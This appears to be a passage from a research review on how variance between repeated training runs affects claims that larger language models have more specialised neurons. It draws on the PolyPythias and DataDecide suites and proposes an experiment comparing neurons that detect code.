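Two training runs of the same model give slightly different results, so researchers need to know how much runs vary before they attribute a difference to model size. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models. The versions differ in their starting weights, the order of their data and how documents are joined into training sequences. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size.

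Accuracy was mostly stable across runs, but the models often disagreed about individual questions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with the same average score may therefore also differ in their neurons.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and named entities. Scores rose consistently with model size. The final efficiency of the representations was similar at all sizes on grammatical tasks, but on tasks about meaning it was better in models above 100 million parameters. These probes combined information from all layers, so the results don't show whether single neurons became better detectors.

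Suppose a specialisation score has a standard deviation of s between runs of the same model size. With n runs at each of two sizes, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n). The table shows how large the difference must be to pass a conventional 95% test, assuming roughly normal variation.

| Runs at each size | Difference needed | If s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with s known from elsewhere | 2.8s | 0.028 |
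| 3 | 2.3s | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.9s | 0.009 |

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, the AUC of the best single unit rose by 0.027 from Qwen 3 1.7B to 4B and by 0.022 from Gemma 3 1B to 4B. Nobody has measured s for these models. If it were 0.005, each increase would be convincing on its own. If it were 0.01, neither would be, though increases in three separate families are harder to dismiss.

Testing more neurons or features in one model doesn't solve this problem. A thousand neurons from one run can give a precise average for that run, but they share the same starting weights and training. If those starting weights happen to lower every neuron's score, testing more neurons won't reveal it.

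Van der Wal and colleagues also identified two outliers among their fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, with sudden jumps in loss. A researcher who picked one run of that size at random would have had a 20% chance of choosing an outlier. Researchers should report results with and without such runs, and decide how to identify them before looking at neuron scores.

The spread measured in small models may not apply to larger ones. The two outliers were at the largest size tested, which weakly suggests that variation could grow with size. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, accuracy at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation between runs of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks.

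Repeated runs also make it easier to spot effects of training time. In PolyPythias, accuracy fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this to earlier work on saturation, in which a small model's representations have too few dimensions for the vocabulary it must predict. Comparing only the final checkpoints could therefore set a large model near its peak accuracy against a small model whose accuracy has already fallen.

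The PolyPythias models are also useful for matching neurons. Dravid and colleagues compare models from different families, so data and tokenizers differ within each pair. With PolyPythias, researchers could match runs of the same size, with the same tokenizer and almost the same data, and check whether the number of matches still grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The published configurations of the 14M, 31M and 70M models all have six layers, with residual widths of 128, 256 and 512, so comparing these sizes would show the effect of width alone. Each size has 45 possible pairs of runs.

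### A comparison that existing models allow

The DataDecide models let researchers test whether wider models have more specialised neurons for code, and whether this depends on how much code is in the training data. Seven of the 14 sizes have 16 layers: 20M, 60M, 90M, 300M, 530M, 750M and 1B. Across these seven, residual width grows from 192 to 2,048 dimensions and the total neuron count from 12,288 to 131,072, while tokens per parameter stay between about 85 and 110.

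The comparison would use these seven sizes, trained on Dolma 1.7 with and without code, with three runs each. Magnusson and colleagues stopped the repeated runs of smaller models once they had used a quarter of the compute of a full 1B run. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a full 530M run needs about 24% of the compute of a full 1B run, and the 530M repeats should be complete. The 750M repeats would stop a little over halfway, which leaves six sizes with three full runs.

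1. Collect source code in several programming languages, along with news, legal text and scientific text, all written after the Dolma collection was assembled. Use equal amounts of each, and split them by document into parts for choosing neurons and for scoring them.
2. Treat positive and negative activations as separate units, because the MLP layers are gated. Score every unit as a detector of each programming language against the others, and of each kind of prose against the rest.
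3. For each model, report the 99.9th percentile of the scores and the share of units above a threshold fixed in advance. Repeat the analysis on equal-sized pools of neurons and on untrained copies.
4. Plot both results against the number of neurons, separately for the two recipes, and compare the slopes.

If the slope for code is steeper when the training data contain code, the effect of width depends on the data, and extra neurons would go to code mainly when there is enough of it to learn from. If the slopes are similar, the larger models may be using general features, such as brackets and indentation, or may have learned from code left in web pages. The scores for legal and scientific text serve as a control, because removing code from the training data should hardly affect them.

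The repeated runs also help determine how small a difference this test could detect. If the spread s is about the same for every size and recipe, researchers can estimate it from all six complete sizes and both recipes together. A difference between two sizes then needs to exceed about 1.7s to be detected, compared with 2.3s when s is estimated only from the runs at those two sizes. To detect that the effect of size depends on the recipe, researchers would need the difference between the two sizes to change by about 2.4s from one recipe to the other.

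Model size is still confounded with the amount of training, learning rate and batch size. The 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the 20M model on only 1.9 billion. The Gemstones models can help with the difference in training tokens, because they also trained on Dolma 1.7 but used 350 billion tokens at every size. If specialisation rose with width in both suites, it would be hard to attribute the rise to how either suite sets the amount of training.

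### Runs that are still missing

No suite described here varies the number of neurons per layer in a language model while keeping the residual stream width, depth and data fixed. The most direct way to test the effect of extra neurons would be to train models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 neurons per residual dimension, preferably with several runs of each.

A second gap is the lack of a suite that varies both tokenizer and model size. Training models with four of the TokSuite tokenizers, at three or four sizes each, would be enough to show whether a trend with size depends on how the text is split.

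Repeated runs of larger models are also scarce. EleutherAI estimated that 25 runs of every Pythia model would cost about $10 million. Pythia's best width comparison is between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same number of layers, but the 410M model has ten runs and the 1.4B model has one. Nine more runs of the 1.4B model would make this comparison much stronger. By *Pythia*'s figures, they would take about 64,000 GPU-hours, less than the 72,300 that EleutherAI used to train the 12B model once.
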